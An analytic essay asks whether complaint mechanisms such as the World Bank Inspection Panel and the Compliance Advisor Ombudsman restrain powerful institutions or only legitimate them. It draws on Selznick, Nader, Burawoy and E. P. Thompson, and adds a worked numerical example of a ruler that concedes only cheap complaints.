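# Do Complaint Channels Restrain Powerful Institutions or Legitimate Them?

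## What complaint channels are and how to tell restraint from legitimation

A complaint channel is a standing procedure, short of an ordinary court, through which people can contest an institution's conduct. Employers run them for staff, governments for residents, and development banks for people who live near the dams, roads and mines that the banks finance. These procedures matter most to people who have no other way to influence the institution. A farmer who loses her field to a dam that the World Bank helped finance cannot vote out the Bank's directors or leave as a customer could, and she may find no court that will hear a claim against the Bank. But she can complain to an office that the Bank itself set up. Susan Park's *Environmental Recourse at the Multilateral Development Banks* defines international complaint bodies partly as giving people a right to seek recourse "especially where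 they have no access to a liability mechanism". She adds that most of them offer a hearing that may lead to redress but do not promise a remedy.

Critics think the procedure draws the farmer away from the protest and into correspondence, treats a fault in how the Bank lends as her personal problem, and lets the Bank call itself accountable while the dam goes up as planned. Defenders point to projects that banks cancelled and rules they rewrote after people complained. The same dispute would arise over a state or company that came to dominate AI and gave the people under its power a way to complain.

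The disagreement is about two effects. Restraint is a change in what the institution decides or does that would not have happened without the channel. Legitimation is an increase in people's acceptance of the institution's authority, whether or not the institution deserves it.

### Who controls a complaint

The World Bank's Inspection Panel is a useful example of a complaint channel because other development banks modeled theirs on it. The Bank created it in 1993, after protests against the Narmada dams in India, to hear complaints about public-sector projects. It was the first accountability mechanism, the usual name for a development bank's office that receives complaints from people harmed by the bank's projects. The Bank's President nominates the Panel's three members, and the Board of Executive Directors, who represent the member governments, appoints them for a single five-year term.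 They may never work for the World Bank Group afterwards. The World Bank (2025) set the current rules in a March 2025 resolution, and the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) specify the deadlines.

The farmer must file with at least one neighbour who shares her concern, and somebody must already have raised the matter with Bank staff. The complaint must allege that the Bank's failure to follow its own policies has harmed them or is likely to, though they need not know which policy. The Panel has 15 business days to register the complaint, and Management (the staff who run the Bank's lending) then has 21 to respond. The Panel has another 21 to decide whether the complaint is eligible, regardless of Management's view, and whether to recommend an investigation.

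The Board authorizes the investigation, but the resolution leaves it little room to refuse. At this point the Board may discuss only technical matters, such as whether two or more people signed and whether the loan closed too long ago, and not the merits.

Before any investigation, a separate Dispute Resolution Service offers mediation between the complainants and the borrower, normally a government. Either side can decline. If both accept, the Panel waits up to a year, or eighteen months if both want more time. A signed agreement closes the case with no finding on the Bank's conduct, although under the Panel's procedures, any eligible issue the agreement leaves out goes back to the Panel.

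If mediation fails or nobody wants it, the Panel investigates, with access to the Bank's files and staff. The Panel has the most freedom at this stage, but within limits that matter a good deal to the farmer. The government must consent to visits. The Panel cannot delay or stop the project, so the builders may finish the dam before the Panel finishes its report. It must also measure harm against the situation without the project, so the Bank's failure to deliver a promised irrigation canal counts as harm only if it leaves people worse off than they were before.

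The report goes to the Board. Until the Board has considered it, the farmer may read it in the Bank's country office on two consecutive working days, after signing a confidentiality agreement, and she may not copy any of it.

Management, not the Panel, then has six weeks to write an action plan. It must consult the complainants and get the borrower's agreement to anything that needs the borrower's help. The Board decides whether to approve the plan. The Panel may tell the Board whether Management consulted people properly, but the Board may not ask for the Panel's opinion on the rest of the plan.

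Management also monitors its own plan. In 2019, the Bank's own evaluators accused managers of failing to carry out such plans properly, according to Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff*. In 2020, the Board added the option of an independent check, which the resolution describes as a "reassurance tool for avoiding reputational risks". To decide whether to recommend one, the Panel answers eight yes-or-no questions on matters such as urgency and the risk of retaliation. It recommends no check if two or fewer answers are yes, and a site visit requires at least six.

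Kolo and Fahrney's *The World Bank Inspection Panel Literature Review* examined an earlier version of these rules and concluded that Management and the Board check the Panel at every step. That seems too strong for the early stages, since the Board has almost no grounds for blocking an investigation, but it is about right for remedy and monitoring. The Panel can say what the Bank did wrong, but Management, whose work it has just criticized, and the Board, which approved the project, decide what happens next.

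### Advisory findings and mediation

The Panel's findings are advisory, so the institution decides what to do about them. A binding finding, like a court judgment, would oblige it to act.

Channels also differ in the outcome they are designed to produce. The Panel does compliance review, which investigates whether the institution broke its own rules. Dispute resolution is mediation between the complainants and whoever operates the project, and it may or may not end in an agreement, but it makes no finding of fault. Mediation can get the farmer compensation without her having to prove anything against the Bank, but it depends on the other side's willingness to talk. Compliance review doesn't require that willingness, but it may produce a report without getting her field back.

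The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) both restrains the institutions it oversees and legitimates them. Since 1999 it has heard complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, and MIGA, the Group's political-risk insurer. Under its current policy (CAO 2021), a single person can file a complaint. If the complainant and the company both want mediation, they get it. Otherwise the case goes to compliance review. CAO decides whether to investigate, and the Board can overturn that decision only at management's request and on technical grounds. After making a finding, however, CAO can only recommend action. Management writes the action plan, the Board approves it, and CAO monitors only what the approved plan covers, so it does not monitor findings for which management proposes no action.

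A recent Cambodian case shows how much it matters that CAO's role is advisory. Two Cambodian NGOs complained in 2022 about microfinance lenders that IFC had invested in. ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists, describes the lenders' debt collection as aggressive. CAO concluded in June 2023 that the case merited an investigation, and the Board reviewed that decision for part of the summer, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* (2023) records. CAO's 142-page report, published in June 2026, found that IFC "did not comply" with its own duties to protect poor and vulnerable people, as Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) recounts. The same day, the Board announced that there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC, 2026). It nonetheless approved a plan to help the 18 complainants, with a local facilitator to work on loan restructuring, deferred repayments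 or lower interest. CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced her resignation the next day.

The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) calls the override unprecedented and predicts that the Board will ignore later findings whenever they are inconvenient. The Center is a campaign group, and one case cannot confirm its forecast. But the case shows that the Board can reject a finding of fault after an investigation is over, even though CAO's policy bars the Board from any editorial role in the investigation report.

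The World Bank (2026) announced in June that its Boards had approved merging the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO into one body, and that the existing rules would stay in force in the meantime.

### Three charges that can come apart

Critics of complaint channels tend to conflate three criticisms. Any of them can be true while the others are false, and each requires different evidence.

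Absorption is the diversion of protest, litigation or political pressure into a procedure that the institution controls. Some of the Panel's rules could support a critic's claim that this happens. The Panel and Management are both supposed to turn journalists away while an investigation is open, and the parties to a mediation may keep their agreement secret. Park notes that some international bodies may act only if nobody has gone to court, which makes people choose between a complaint and a lawsuit. But the Panel's resolution does not require complainants to stop protesting or drop a lawsuit. They might stop anyway, because a case takes up time they used to spend organizing. Only evidence about what complainants do can show whether they stop.

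Individualization means treating harm caused by a general policy as a set of separate personal problems. The World Bank Group's rules for accepting complaints tend to counter this. The Panel refuses lone complainants, and CAO declines a single worker's complaint about working conditions unless the problem looks systemic. But both bodies ask whether staff followed the institution's policies, and neither may rule on whether those policies are any good. They are therefore largely unable to address structural harm, which results from an institution's general rules or business model rather than a lapse in one case. If a resettlement policy underpaid every family it affected and staff followed it exactly, a compliance review would find nothing wrong.

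Cambodia is a purer example. In July 2026, the Board told CAO to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones for now (CAO 2026). CAO was also to ask 11 further complainants whether they would like the same help as the first 18 "without pursuing an investigation". Each of them may well be better off accepting, but CAO would then not examine in their cases whether IFC had been investing in a harmful kind of lending. IFC's plan also includes general measures, such as support for a national financial ombudsman and better certification for some 65,000 credit officers. The charge therefore fits the handling of the remaining complainants better than the plan as a whole.

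The third charge is legitimation. "Legitimacy" can mean that people regard an institution's authority as proper and go along with its decisions, or that the institution has a moral right to rule. Surveys can measure acceptance, but establishing a moral right takes an argument about consent, fairness or results. A skilful institution may win acceptance it has no right to, and a fair one may be widely distrusted. In the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer, who wrote his doctorate on the Panel, describes the Panel as a concession that communities extracted from the Bank, and argues that its survival gave the Bank "a credible claim to legitimacy before a sceptical public". He means this as praise, but a harsher critic could accept his account and object to the Panel for that reason. Legitimation is a fault only when acceptance rises and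 the institution has done nothing to earn it, so anyone making the charge must first find out how much restraint there was.

### Grading restraint

Restraint comes in degrees, and a four-step scale is enough for most purposes:

1. The institution gives redress to one complainant or group.
2. It changes one project.
3. It changes a general rule, and its conduct changes with the rule.
4. It abandons a major decision that it wanted to carry out.

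The steps rank how far the channel restrains the institution from doing what it wants, not how much people benefit. Compensating ten thousand families in a valley may do more good than a new rule, but it still counts as step one if the Bank carries on as before.

Each step must be compared with what would have happened without the channel, to test whether the institution behaved differently because people could complain. The Panel makes a different comparison, asking whether people are worse off than they would have been without the project. The test used here is demanding, and it can still give the channel too much credit or too little. Suppose that a bank withdraws from a dam eight months after a complaint. If there were also marches, a hostile parliament and a rising budget, the complaint may have contributed nothing. But if a project officer moves a road away from a village because she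 dreads an investigation, the channel has restrained her even though nobody used it, and no record of complaints will show it. The requirement to approach Management first hides more of the channel's effect, since a problem that staff fix at that point never becomes a case.

On this scale, the Cambodian plan reaches step one if IFC carries it out, because IFC probably would not have singled out those 18 borrowers without the complaint. The certification and ombudsman measures might reach step three. IFC says it is drawing lessons from the case, which is some evidence that the complaint led to these measures, but the statement comes from the institution under criticism and concerns measures it has not yet taken.

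Restraint and legitimation are separate dimensions, so evidence for one does not count against the other. A complaint channel can restrain an institution, legitimate it, do both, or do neither. The examples below only illustrate these combinations, because acceptance is seldom measured alongside the outcome of a case.

- Both: Bradlow, in *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, written with David Hunter, counts a complaint about the risks of a Ugandan road project to women and children as a win, and wins of that kind are what could make Schäfer's claim to legitimacy credible.
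- Restraint without legitimation: the 18 Cambodian borrowers are due some relief, yet Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* has its verdict in the title.
- Legitimation without restraint: in an invented case, a landlord hears out every tenant, imposes the rent increase he had already settled on, and finds the tenants readier to pay it.
- Neither: Bradlow says that CAO's finding against IFC over a coal-fired power plant in India was ignored. This is probably the Tata Mundra plant, over which, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IFC and MIGA must walk the accountability walk* (2020), IFC was also facing a lawsuit.

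## Theories of how complaint channels protect power, and the replies

All three charges are older than the Inspection Panel. Scholars developed them by studying a New Deal farm program, Mexican village courts, an American engine factory and the English law on deer stealing. None of these scholars had development banks in mind, and their original arguments are more hedged than the slogans critics have since taken from them.

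### Co-optation at the Tennessee Valley Authority

The classic account of absorption is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Selznick, a sociologist, studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and make fertilizer in one of the poorest parts of the American South. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions instead of governing the valley from Washington, and Selznick examined how that promise affected the TVA itself. He described the result as co-optation, in which an organization takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or survival.

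Selznick saw the TVA treat strong and weak outsiders very differently. The region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation, which represented better-off farmers, had enough support in Congress to hurt the TVA, so it gave them control of its farm program. In Selznick's account, their people inside the TVA turned it against other New Deal agencies that helped tenant farmers and promoted soil conservation, and persuaded it to stop buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public ownership. Selznick called this informal co-optation. The TVA gave up real power but did not announce it, since an open deal with a lobby would have embarrassed both sides.

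Ordinary farmers, by contrast, joined local associations that helped run fertilizer trials. The TVA could present these associations as democracy at work, while county agents who worked for the colleges kept control. This was formal co-optation, in which the farmers shared the responsibility and labour of the program but gained no power over it.

A complaint channel amounts to formal co-optation when complainants take part in the procedure but have no influence over the result. The World Bank's action plans come close to this. Management must consult the farmer whose field is under water, and can then say it did so, even if nothing she said went into the plan. Selznick's distinction suggests testing whether anything she says can change a decision that Management would rather keep.

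In his case, however, the TVA did change its conduct, which counts against the view that co-optation is pure absorption. It changed for the colleges and the Farm Bureau, which could have damaged it without any procedure. If complaint channels work the same way, they will restrain institutions mainly for complainants with powerful allies.

It is also unclear how much of the TVA's history co-optation explains. *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis of Selznick's book, emphasizes conflicts within the New Deal, policy networks and "ruthless domination". To the extent that some groups simply defeated others, the TVA's early years are weaker evidence that inviting opponents in disarms them.

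### Harmony in place of rights

Selznick's outsiders were given a seat, but the anthropologist Laura Nader was more worried about what happens to a dispute once it enters a procedure that treats conflict itself as the problem. Nader (1997), in *Controlling Processes*, calls this coercive harmony, which *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power*, a study of African mediation, describes as "the pressuring of people or groups to limit disputing".

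Nader's main example comes from the United States, where movements for civil rights, women's rights, consumer rights and other causes pressed their claims through the courts in the 1960s. Warren Burger, Chief Justice from 1969 to 1986, then championed alternative dispute resolution, which moves cases out of court and into mediation or arbitration. He argued that Americans would become more "civilized" if they relied less on adversarial lawsuits. Burger invited Nader to a 1976 conference in St. Paul that helped to launch the movement. According to *A Life in the Law*, she confounded the other participants by arguing that more people should have access to the formal legal system.

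Nader objects that mediation restricts what the parties can say. Drawing on a 1991 attack on mandatory mediation by Trina Grillo, a law professor and mediator, she argues that whoever runs the session decides how the problem is defined. The mediator limits talk of fault and of the past, and discourages anger. The proceedings are private and usually unrecorded, so the next person with the same grievance starts from nothing. Nader found the same habits in negotiations over international rivers such as the Danube and the Ganges, where people referred to toxic poisoning as a "perception of toxic poisoning". She reports that the stronger parties in the river disputes preferred to negotiate. *The Underside of Conflict Management* (Nader 2001) argues that the harmony model denies the unequal power of the two sides.

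This applies to only half of what the World Bank Group offers. Mediation of complaints to CAO or the Panel fits her description quite well, but compliance review is much closer to what she wanted, since it can end in a finding of fault. An institution that steered every complainant toward mediation would be doing what she feared, but it could avoid this, or at least reduce it, by letting complainants choose and publishing the results of both processes.

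Nader's historical claim is weaker than her account of the procedure. She says that harmony became a virtue in an effort to quell the rights movements and cool the protests against the Vietnam War, and that Americans had become "subdued and apathetic" by the time she was writing. Her evidence is mostly the sequence of events, Burger's rhetoric and a long list of settings where mediation spread. But protest may have declined because the war had ended, Congress had passed several of the laws that the movements wanted, and movements often fade anyway. She accuses the promoters of dispute resolution of offering almost no hard data, but she also has no data on how many people would have marched or sued if nobody had offered them mediation.

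Nader also supplies the best counterexample to her own thesis. Between 1957 and 1969 she did fieldwork among the mountain Zapotec of Oaxaca, Mexico. Their village courts favored compromise, and they liked to say that a bad agreement is better than a good fight. Nader thinks the Spanish crown and its missionaries probably introduced this ideal of harmony to pacify the villages. The villagers then used it to protect their independence, since outside authorities had little excuse to come in as long as the villagers kept the peace among themselves.

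The Zapotec, unlike farmers who complain to a development bank, ran their own courts. Conciliation seems to serve whoever controls the forum, and those farmers usually don't control it. Nader accordingly did not conclude that people should refuse to complain. *Personal Encounters with the Work of Laura Nader* describes her comparing American complaint-handling with Zapotec justice and advocating redress both within and outside the formal legal system.

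### Filing as a way to organize

The best reply to Selznick and Nader is that a complaint and a protest need not compete for the same people, because filing can bring people together. The farmer and the neighbour who files with her must agree on what happened and when, collect documents, and decide who will speak. That work prepares them better for a march or a lawsuit than only grumbling to each other would.

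The procedure can also give villagers evidence they could not get themselves. Management's response to a complaint commits the Bank to a version of events, and an investigation draws on internal files. A finding that the Bank broke its own resettlement policy is then useful to a newspaper or an opposition politician, and perhaps to a court. Even a refusal can help an organizer, who can tell people that the villagers tried the official route and it failed.

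English history offers some support. E. P. Thompson found that villagers who were losing their common land fought in court for as long as they could, "if they could find a purse and a lawyer" (quoted in Cole 2001, *An Unqualified Human Good*). When the legal route closed, Thompson wrote, they "still felt a sense of legal wrong", so they seem to have kept the habit of claiming rights after they had lost the chance of winning.

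How well this reply works depends on details that critics and defenders both tend to skip. An investigation helps a protest only if the findings come out while there is still something to protest about, and the Panel's complainants may not copy the report until the Board has considered it. A confidential settlement produces no evidence that anyone else can use. Complaining also takes time and money, and a small group of villagers has little of either. Both sides' arguments are plausible, so theory cannot show which effect was larger without records of what complainants did after they filed.

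A case Nader mentions shows why complainants want something outside the institution to fall back on. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States withdrew from the case, and soon afterwards from its agreement to comply with the court's decisions. Nader uses it to show that powerful states turn to negotiation when weaker ones begin to use the courts. It also shows that formal rights do not bind a party strong enough to leave. Preferring courts to mediation doesn't solve that problem, but political pressure sometimes can.

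### Industrial citizens

*Manufacturing Consent* (1979), by the Marxist sociologist Michael Burawoy, makes the charge of individualization most fully. Burawoy took a job as a machine operator at a plant he calls Allied. By coincidence, another sociologist, Donald Roy, had worked in the same factory thirty years earlier, so Burawoy could compare the two periods. He asked why the workers worked as hard as they did without anyone forcing them to, whereas industrial sociologists, including Roy, had usually asked why workers did not work harder.

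Burawoy thought the factory itself produced workers' consent, in three ways that reinforced each other. Operators on piece rates turned their quotas into a game, which they called "making out", and anyone who plays a game tends to stop questioning its rules. A system that let workers bid for better jobs by seniority gave them a reason to stay and to see their future as individual advancement. The third was what Burawoy called the internal state, the institutions that governed conflict inside the plant, including collective bargaining and the grievance procedure.

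In rough outline, a worker who felt wronged went to the union, and she had a case if its officers found that management had broken a clause in the contract. She had a grievance if the foreman passed her over for a job that her seniority entitled her to, but not if the whole shop thought that piece rates were a way of squeezing them, because the contract allowed piece rates. Burawoy argued that, over time, this grievance procedure taught people to see themselves as "industrial citizens" with individual contractual rights and duties, rather than as members of a class with a common interest against the firm. In *Manufacturing the Ungendered Subject*, Salzinger describes Burawoy's fundamental interest as the way a particular structure of production evokes "an equally particular subjectivity" through everyday practice.

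Burawoy treated the rights as real. Foremen at Allied had less arbitrary power than the ones Roy had worked under, and the grievance procedure held managers as well as workers to the contract. He thought this was part of why it produced consent. On the scale used here, the procedure reached step one many times, and in doing so it secured the general arrangement. His version of the charge is therefore harder to answer than the usual one, because successful grievances are not evidence against it.

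The charge is also hard to confirm from Burawoy's study, which offers three explanations of consent but covers only one factory. Burawoy stresses that between Roy's time and his own, the plant had become part of a multinational corporation with a different market position, and industrial relations had changed across the country. The comparison therefore cannot show what the grievance machinery contributed on its own. Workers at Allied also had a collective route that most complaint channels lack, because the union negotiated a new contract every few years and could challenge the general terms then. A family living below a dam has no such round of bargaining. If every complaint must allege a breach of the existing rules, and people have no other chance to dispute the rules themselves, the procedure will individualize them more thoroughly than the one Burawoy studied.

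### Precedent and grouped cases

Individual cases can nonetheless produce general rules, as the common law shows. Judges in England and the United States decide each dispute on its own facts, and Cole points out that the rules evolve from case to case. Some of Thompson's copyholders, tenants whose title rested on the records of the manor, won in the eighteenth century by relying on sixteenth-century precedents from other people's disputes.

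A complaint channel could do the same if it published reasons for each decision, if whoever decided the next case had to follow those reasons or explain why not, and if the institution had to apply the result to people in the same position who never complained. The last condition matters most and is probably the hardest to enforce.

Grouping cases also helps by making a policy visible. If one family receives 12 percent less for its house than the resettlement plan promised, that might be a clerical error. But a clerical error is very unlikely if 400 families in the valley each received 12 percent less, and the person handling the complaints will start to ask who set the rate. A group can also share the cost of a surveyor or a lawyer. The institution cannot settle a group's claim by quietly paying off its loudest member unless the others agree.

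Institutions can get around both. One that faces hundreds of similar complaints over the years can settle the strong ones early and let the weak ones go to a decision, so that the precedents favour it. Each settlement may be generous, and the complainant may be right to accept it. The World Bank Group offered the remaining Cambodian borrowers immediate help in return for no investigation, and that offer has this structure whatever the Board's motive was.

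A ruler with the power to change a rule can simply remove the right that a precedent protects. Copyholders' precedents protected their right to use common land until Parliament enclosed it, which made the land private property and ended the right, usually with little or no compensation. Precedent answers the charge that a complaint channel can't get beyond one person's problem, but not the charge that it can't reach structural harm. If a body may only ask whether staff followed the rules, even a large number of its decisions won't address harm caused by the rules themselves.

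### Thompson on law that binds nobody

Theories of legitimation usually hold that an institution sets up a procedure because having one looks respectable, and that people then defer to the institution whether or not the procedure works. The sociologist Lauren Edelman expressed this suspicion by calling employers' grievance procedures a "rational myth". E. P. Thompson's conclusion to *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is the most interesting reply, partly because most of the book supports the critics' case.

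Thompson was a Marxist historian of English working people. He wrote about the Black Act of 1723, which Parliament named after the blackened faces of the men it was aimed at. The Act extended the death penalty to deer stealing, tree cutting and similar offences. Landowners had been taking away the offenders' customary rights to hunt and forage. Thompson called it a bad law, made worse by bad judges. After 258 pages, readers expected him to conclude that law is a mask for class power. His widow, Dorothy Thompson, told Cole that he had been leaning that way until the couple had a "very heated discussion" about it. He then added eleven pages in which he called the rule of law "an unqualified human good".

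Thompson's argument, as Cole reports it, starts from the critics' own premise that law functions to make the power of landowners look rightful. Law can do that only if people believe it is fair. If it is plainly partial and unjust, it will "mask nothing, legitimize nothing, contribute nothing to any class's hegemony". It cannot keep looking fair without following its own rules and sometimes "actually being just". A ruling class that wants the benefit of law therefore has to accept some limits on its power. In a later book, Thompson wrote that to stay credible, "the courts must sometimes find for the small man against the great".

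On this argument, a complaint channel that doesn't restrain an institution should not legitimate it for long. If a landlord hears every tenant and then raises the rent anyway, the tenants will realize that their complaints make no difference. If so, critics who say that a channel legitimates an institution must also accept that it sometimes restrains it.

Two of Thompson's critics on the left made objections that also apply to complaint channels. Morton Horwitz, an American legal historian, objected that equal procedures favour people who are good at procedures, "the shrewd, the calculating, and the wealthy". Complaint forms are also open to everyone, but the people who fill them in well are rarely those with the worst problems. Adrian Merritt made the stronger objection. She said Marxists had never denied that the poor sometimes win. In her view, occasional victories were how the system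 worked, because they kept the losers believing in it while the courts went on serving property owners.

Merritt's point exposes a gap in the argument, because Thompson shows that some complaints must succeed but not that any important ones must. A court could always find for the small man in disputes over a fence and against him in disputes over the common, and still meet the requirement that it sometimes find for him. Thompson's own book is largely a record of this pattern, in which the foresters won a few cases but lost the forest.

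Thompson had a reason to think that small victories would lead to larger ones. Law works through general principles, and he thought that its forms and traditions "entailed principles of equity and universality", which rulers had to extend to people of every rank. If a judge protects a squire from arbitrary search on the ground that nobody may search a house without a warrant, he has protected the cottager as well. A principle that rulers accept in a minor case can therefore bind them in a major one. But this only works if the decision rests on a principle, which a complaints officer's refund "as a gesture of goodwill" does not, and if the ruler cannot write an exception.

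Thompson's argument also has a difficulty at an earlier step, the assumption that people judge a procedure by whether it is sometimes just. Experiments have found that people judge a decision fairer when they were allowed to speak about it. This finding, called the voice effect, suggests that some people will accept a procedure before it has benefited anyone. Whether Thompson was right depends heavily on how large the effect is and how long it lasts.

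### Prisoners of their own rhetoric

Thompson said that the rulers of eighteenth-century England became "prisoners of their own rhetoric". They had justified their power for generations by appealing to law and the rights of freeborn Englishmen, so they could not easily ignore either. His example was the fight with Thomas Paine and the radical press at the end of the century. The rulers could have dropped the pretence and ruled by force, but instead, he wrote, "they surrendered to the law". Scholars of international politics describe a similar process, called rhetorical entrapment, in which a government signs a human-rights treaty for the good publicity and its opponents then cite the treaty against it.

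Entrapment through a complaint channel would begin when a bank adopts a resettlement policy, perhaps mainly to reassure its member governments, and a complainant shows that the bank broke it. The bank can then comply or admit to those governments that the policy was for show. If the admission would harm the bank more than providing the remedy, it complies, whatever its motive for adopting the policy. The Inspection Panel depends almost entirely on this mechanism, since its findings are advisory and the rules it applies are the Bank's own.

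The mechanism needs a promise specific enough for someone to prove a breach. "We respect local communities" is too vague. An audience whose opinion the institution cares about must also learn of the breach. Finally, the institution must not be able to revise the promise easily or judge for itself whether it kept it. The IFC case in Cambodia failed on the last point, when the Board overrode CAO's finding. An institution with the final word on its own compliance can avoid being held to its promise, though it may lose trust by doing so.

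Thompson's example is also much less of a surrender than his sentence suggests. In the same decade, Parliament suspended habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court review his detention, and passed new acts against sedition and large meetings. The government kept to the law partly by changing it. The law still restrained the government somewhat, because Parliament had to debate the acts in the open and juries could still acquit.

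Cole defends Thompson by reading him as claiming only that rulers bound by rules, even bad ones, are better than rulers bound by none. That seems right, and it fits the evidence in the book. But it makes the reply a weaker defense of complaint channels. A bank can meet this minimal standard by applying a stingy resettlement policy faithfully to everyone, even though the resettled families still lose money.

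### A ruler who concedes only what is cheap

A worked example with invented numbers shows how far a ruler could exploit the gap that Merritt found. Only the structure of the example is meant to be realistic.

Suppose a ruler receives 1,000 complaints a year. Of these, 900 are easy to grant, such as complaints about a late pension or a rude clerk, and the ruler loses 1 unit by granting each. The other 100 are hard to grant because they challenge things the ruler cares about, such as the route of a canal, and the ruler would lose 50 units by granting each. People keep using the channel and stay off the streets as long as they think a complaint has at least a 30 percent chance of success. If they all lost faith in the channel, the ruler would lose 2,000 units through unrest, 800 from people with easy complaints and 1,200 from people with hard ones.

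The ruler grants a share *p* of the cheap complaints and none of the costly ones. Nine complaints in ten are cheap, so the overall success rate is 0.9*p*. If the public sees only that rate, it keeps believing as long as the rate is at least 0.3, which requires *p* to be at least one third. At that minimum, the ruler grants 300 complaints, at a cost of 300 units, and avoids 2,000 units of unrest.

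More generally, let *s* be the share of all complaints that are easy to grant and *t* the success rate that people require. Then *p*, the share of easy complaints granted, must be at least *t*/*s*. If people require a 30 percent success rate and fewer than 30 percent of complaints are easy, the trick fails, because even granting all of them would leave the overall rate too low. Otherwise, the institution gains whenever these concessions harm it less than the unrest they prevent would.

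| What the public sees | What the ruler grants | Cost of concessions | Cost of unrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel exists | Nothing | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Overall rate only | A third of cheap complaints | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Overall rate only | All cheap complaints | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Rate for each type | A third of cheap complaints | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Rate for each type | A third of cheap and 30 costly complaints | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |

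In the third row, the ruler could grant 90 percent of all complaints, never give way on anything that mattered, and still come out 1,100 units ahead of having no channel. An institution's advertised success rate therefore doesn't show whether it gives way on important matters. Thompson's requirement holds throughout, since complaints do succeed. The channel also restrains the ruler a little, because 300 pensioners and others get something they otherwise wouldn't. But the ruler gains because the credit earned on pensions makes up for refusing to give way on the canal.

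Now suppose somebody publishes the results by type of complaint. People with cheap complaints see a success rate of one in three and carry on as before. People with costly complaints see 0 out of 100 and stop believing in the channel. Winning them back would require the ruler to grant 30 costly complaints, at a cost of 1,500 units. The unrest they can cause would cost the ruler only 1,200, so the ruler lets them riot. Publication has removed the undeserved part of the channel's legitimacy without restraining the ruler.

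Transparency would have restrained the ruler if the people with costly complaints could cause 1,800 units of unrest, perhaps because they work at the main port. The ruler would then rather grant the 30. Transparency ends the false belief in either case, but it leads to restraint only when the people who were being fobbed off have enough power of their own, which is also Selznick's lesson about the Farm Bureau.

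People can also lose this belief without any official statistics. If all the costly complaints come from one valley, the families there will talk to each other and discover that nobody has ever won. The ruler is much safer if the losers are scattered and do not know each other, or if people cannot tell beforehand which type of complaint they have.

A ruler that must publish success rates by category can still cheat. It can draw the categories broadly, so that "land" includes both confiscation by the state and boundary disputes between neighbours, which the ruler loses little by settling fairly. It can also make the complaints it would lose most by upholding ineligible, so that the success rate for complaints against policy is missing from the table rather than shown as zero. An outsider may therefore learn more from figures on the complaints an institution refused to hear than from figures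 on the ones it decided.

### Whether concessions buy quiet

The example assumes that granting a complaint calms the person who made it and affects no one else. Research on protest in autocracies casts doubt on both assumptions, but it covers concessions to crowds, and a quiet payment to one complainant may work differently.

Leuschner and Hellmeier estimate that when governments accommodate protesters' demands, the number of protests rises by 40 percent the following week, as people who have won something push for more. In *Concessions and Information Cascades in Autocracies*, Kishishita, Takagi and Tung (2019) formally model Tocqueville's old remark that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform. They use an information cascade, in which people take what others do as evidence about what they should do themselves. If complaints behave like protests, each concession in the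 example would prompt more complaints on top of its price, and a ruler would make fewer concessions, or make them more quietly.

In *Concessions and Protest Demobilization*, de Vogel and Sun explain why concessions can demobilize protesters even though autocrats often go back on them. They argue that a movement contains moderates, who place some value on the promise itself, and radicals, who care only about reforms the government carries out. The two groups have to act together to keep a protest going, and a promise satisfies enough of the moderates to break that cooperation.

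These findings may be compatible, since a 40 percent rise in the week after a concession does not rule out a later decline. Also, De Vogel and Sun write about promises of future reform, which may work differently from a demand a government has already met.

Their model makes the worked example look worse for people with costly complaints. The example counted the unrest from cheap and costly complaints separately. If people with costly complaints can threaten the ruler only when the pensioners march with them, satisfying the pensioners removes the threat from both groups. The families along the canal might know from the published figures that they have no chance and still be unable to do anything about it. This is the most plausible mechanism for absorption in any of these theories, and it doesn't require anyone to be deceived.

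A ruler may also reduce the cost of a concession by later withdrawing it. *Buying Time*, a preprint on subsidy reforms in Jordan and Egypt, describes governments that reversed an unpopular reform, waited for the protest to disperse, and then reintroduced it. If granting canal complaints for only a year costs 10 units instead of 50, the ruler can afford to win back the families, and the published success rate will look excellent. Figures that count remedies when the institution promises them, with no later check on whether they lasted, cannot detect this.

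### Tolerated protest in China

The ruler in the example already knows which complaints are dangerous, but the government in political scientist Peter Lorentzen's model of protest in China does not. A state without competitive elections, a free press or an independent civil society has trouble finding out which groups are close to revolt and what its own local officials are doing. Lorentzen argues that such a state can gain by informally tolerating, and even encouraging, small protests over narrow economic matters, because they provide this information.

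In the model, protests are most common where discontent is moderate. An increase in protest is therefore not a reliable sign that people are angrier or that the regime is weaker, and may instead mean that the regime has decided to listen.

Lorentzen's government would grant concessions to different people than the ruler in the worked example would. That ruler grants them to whoever is easiest to satisfy, because it only wants a good success rate. A government seeking information has a reason to grant them to the people whose discontent is most dangerous, since those are the people it was trying to find. Its concessions may then address serious grievances, and local officials may lose out. From the point of view of a villager with a corrupt county chief, that can be real restraint. It doesn't help her if the problem is a central government policy, because the central government doesn't need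 a protest to learn about its own decisions.

A complaint channel also serves this purpose less well than a protest. People who block a road show they are serious by taking a risk. Filing a form takes little effort or risk, so a government that reads the forms will struggle to tell desperate villages from merely annoyed ones unless it makes complaining harder or counts how many people sign. Even a well-meaning institution therefore has a reason to put obstacles in the way, and outsiders can't easily tell these from obstacles meant to keep people out.

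Lorentzen's account fits a period when Beijing was willing to tolerate some disorder. Cai and Chen (2022) write that accommodating people stops grievances from piling up but takes resources. Under Xi Jinping, they add, the central government has since given priority to social control and signalled that it will tolerate local governments' use of coercion. Large protests have been uncommon in recent years.

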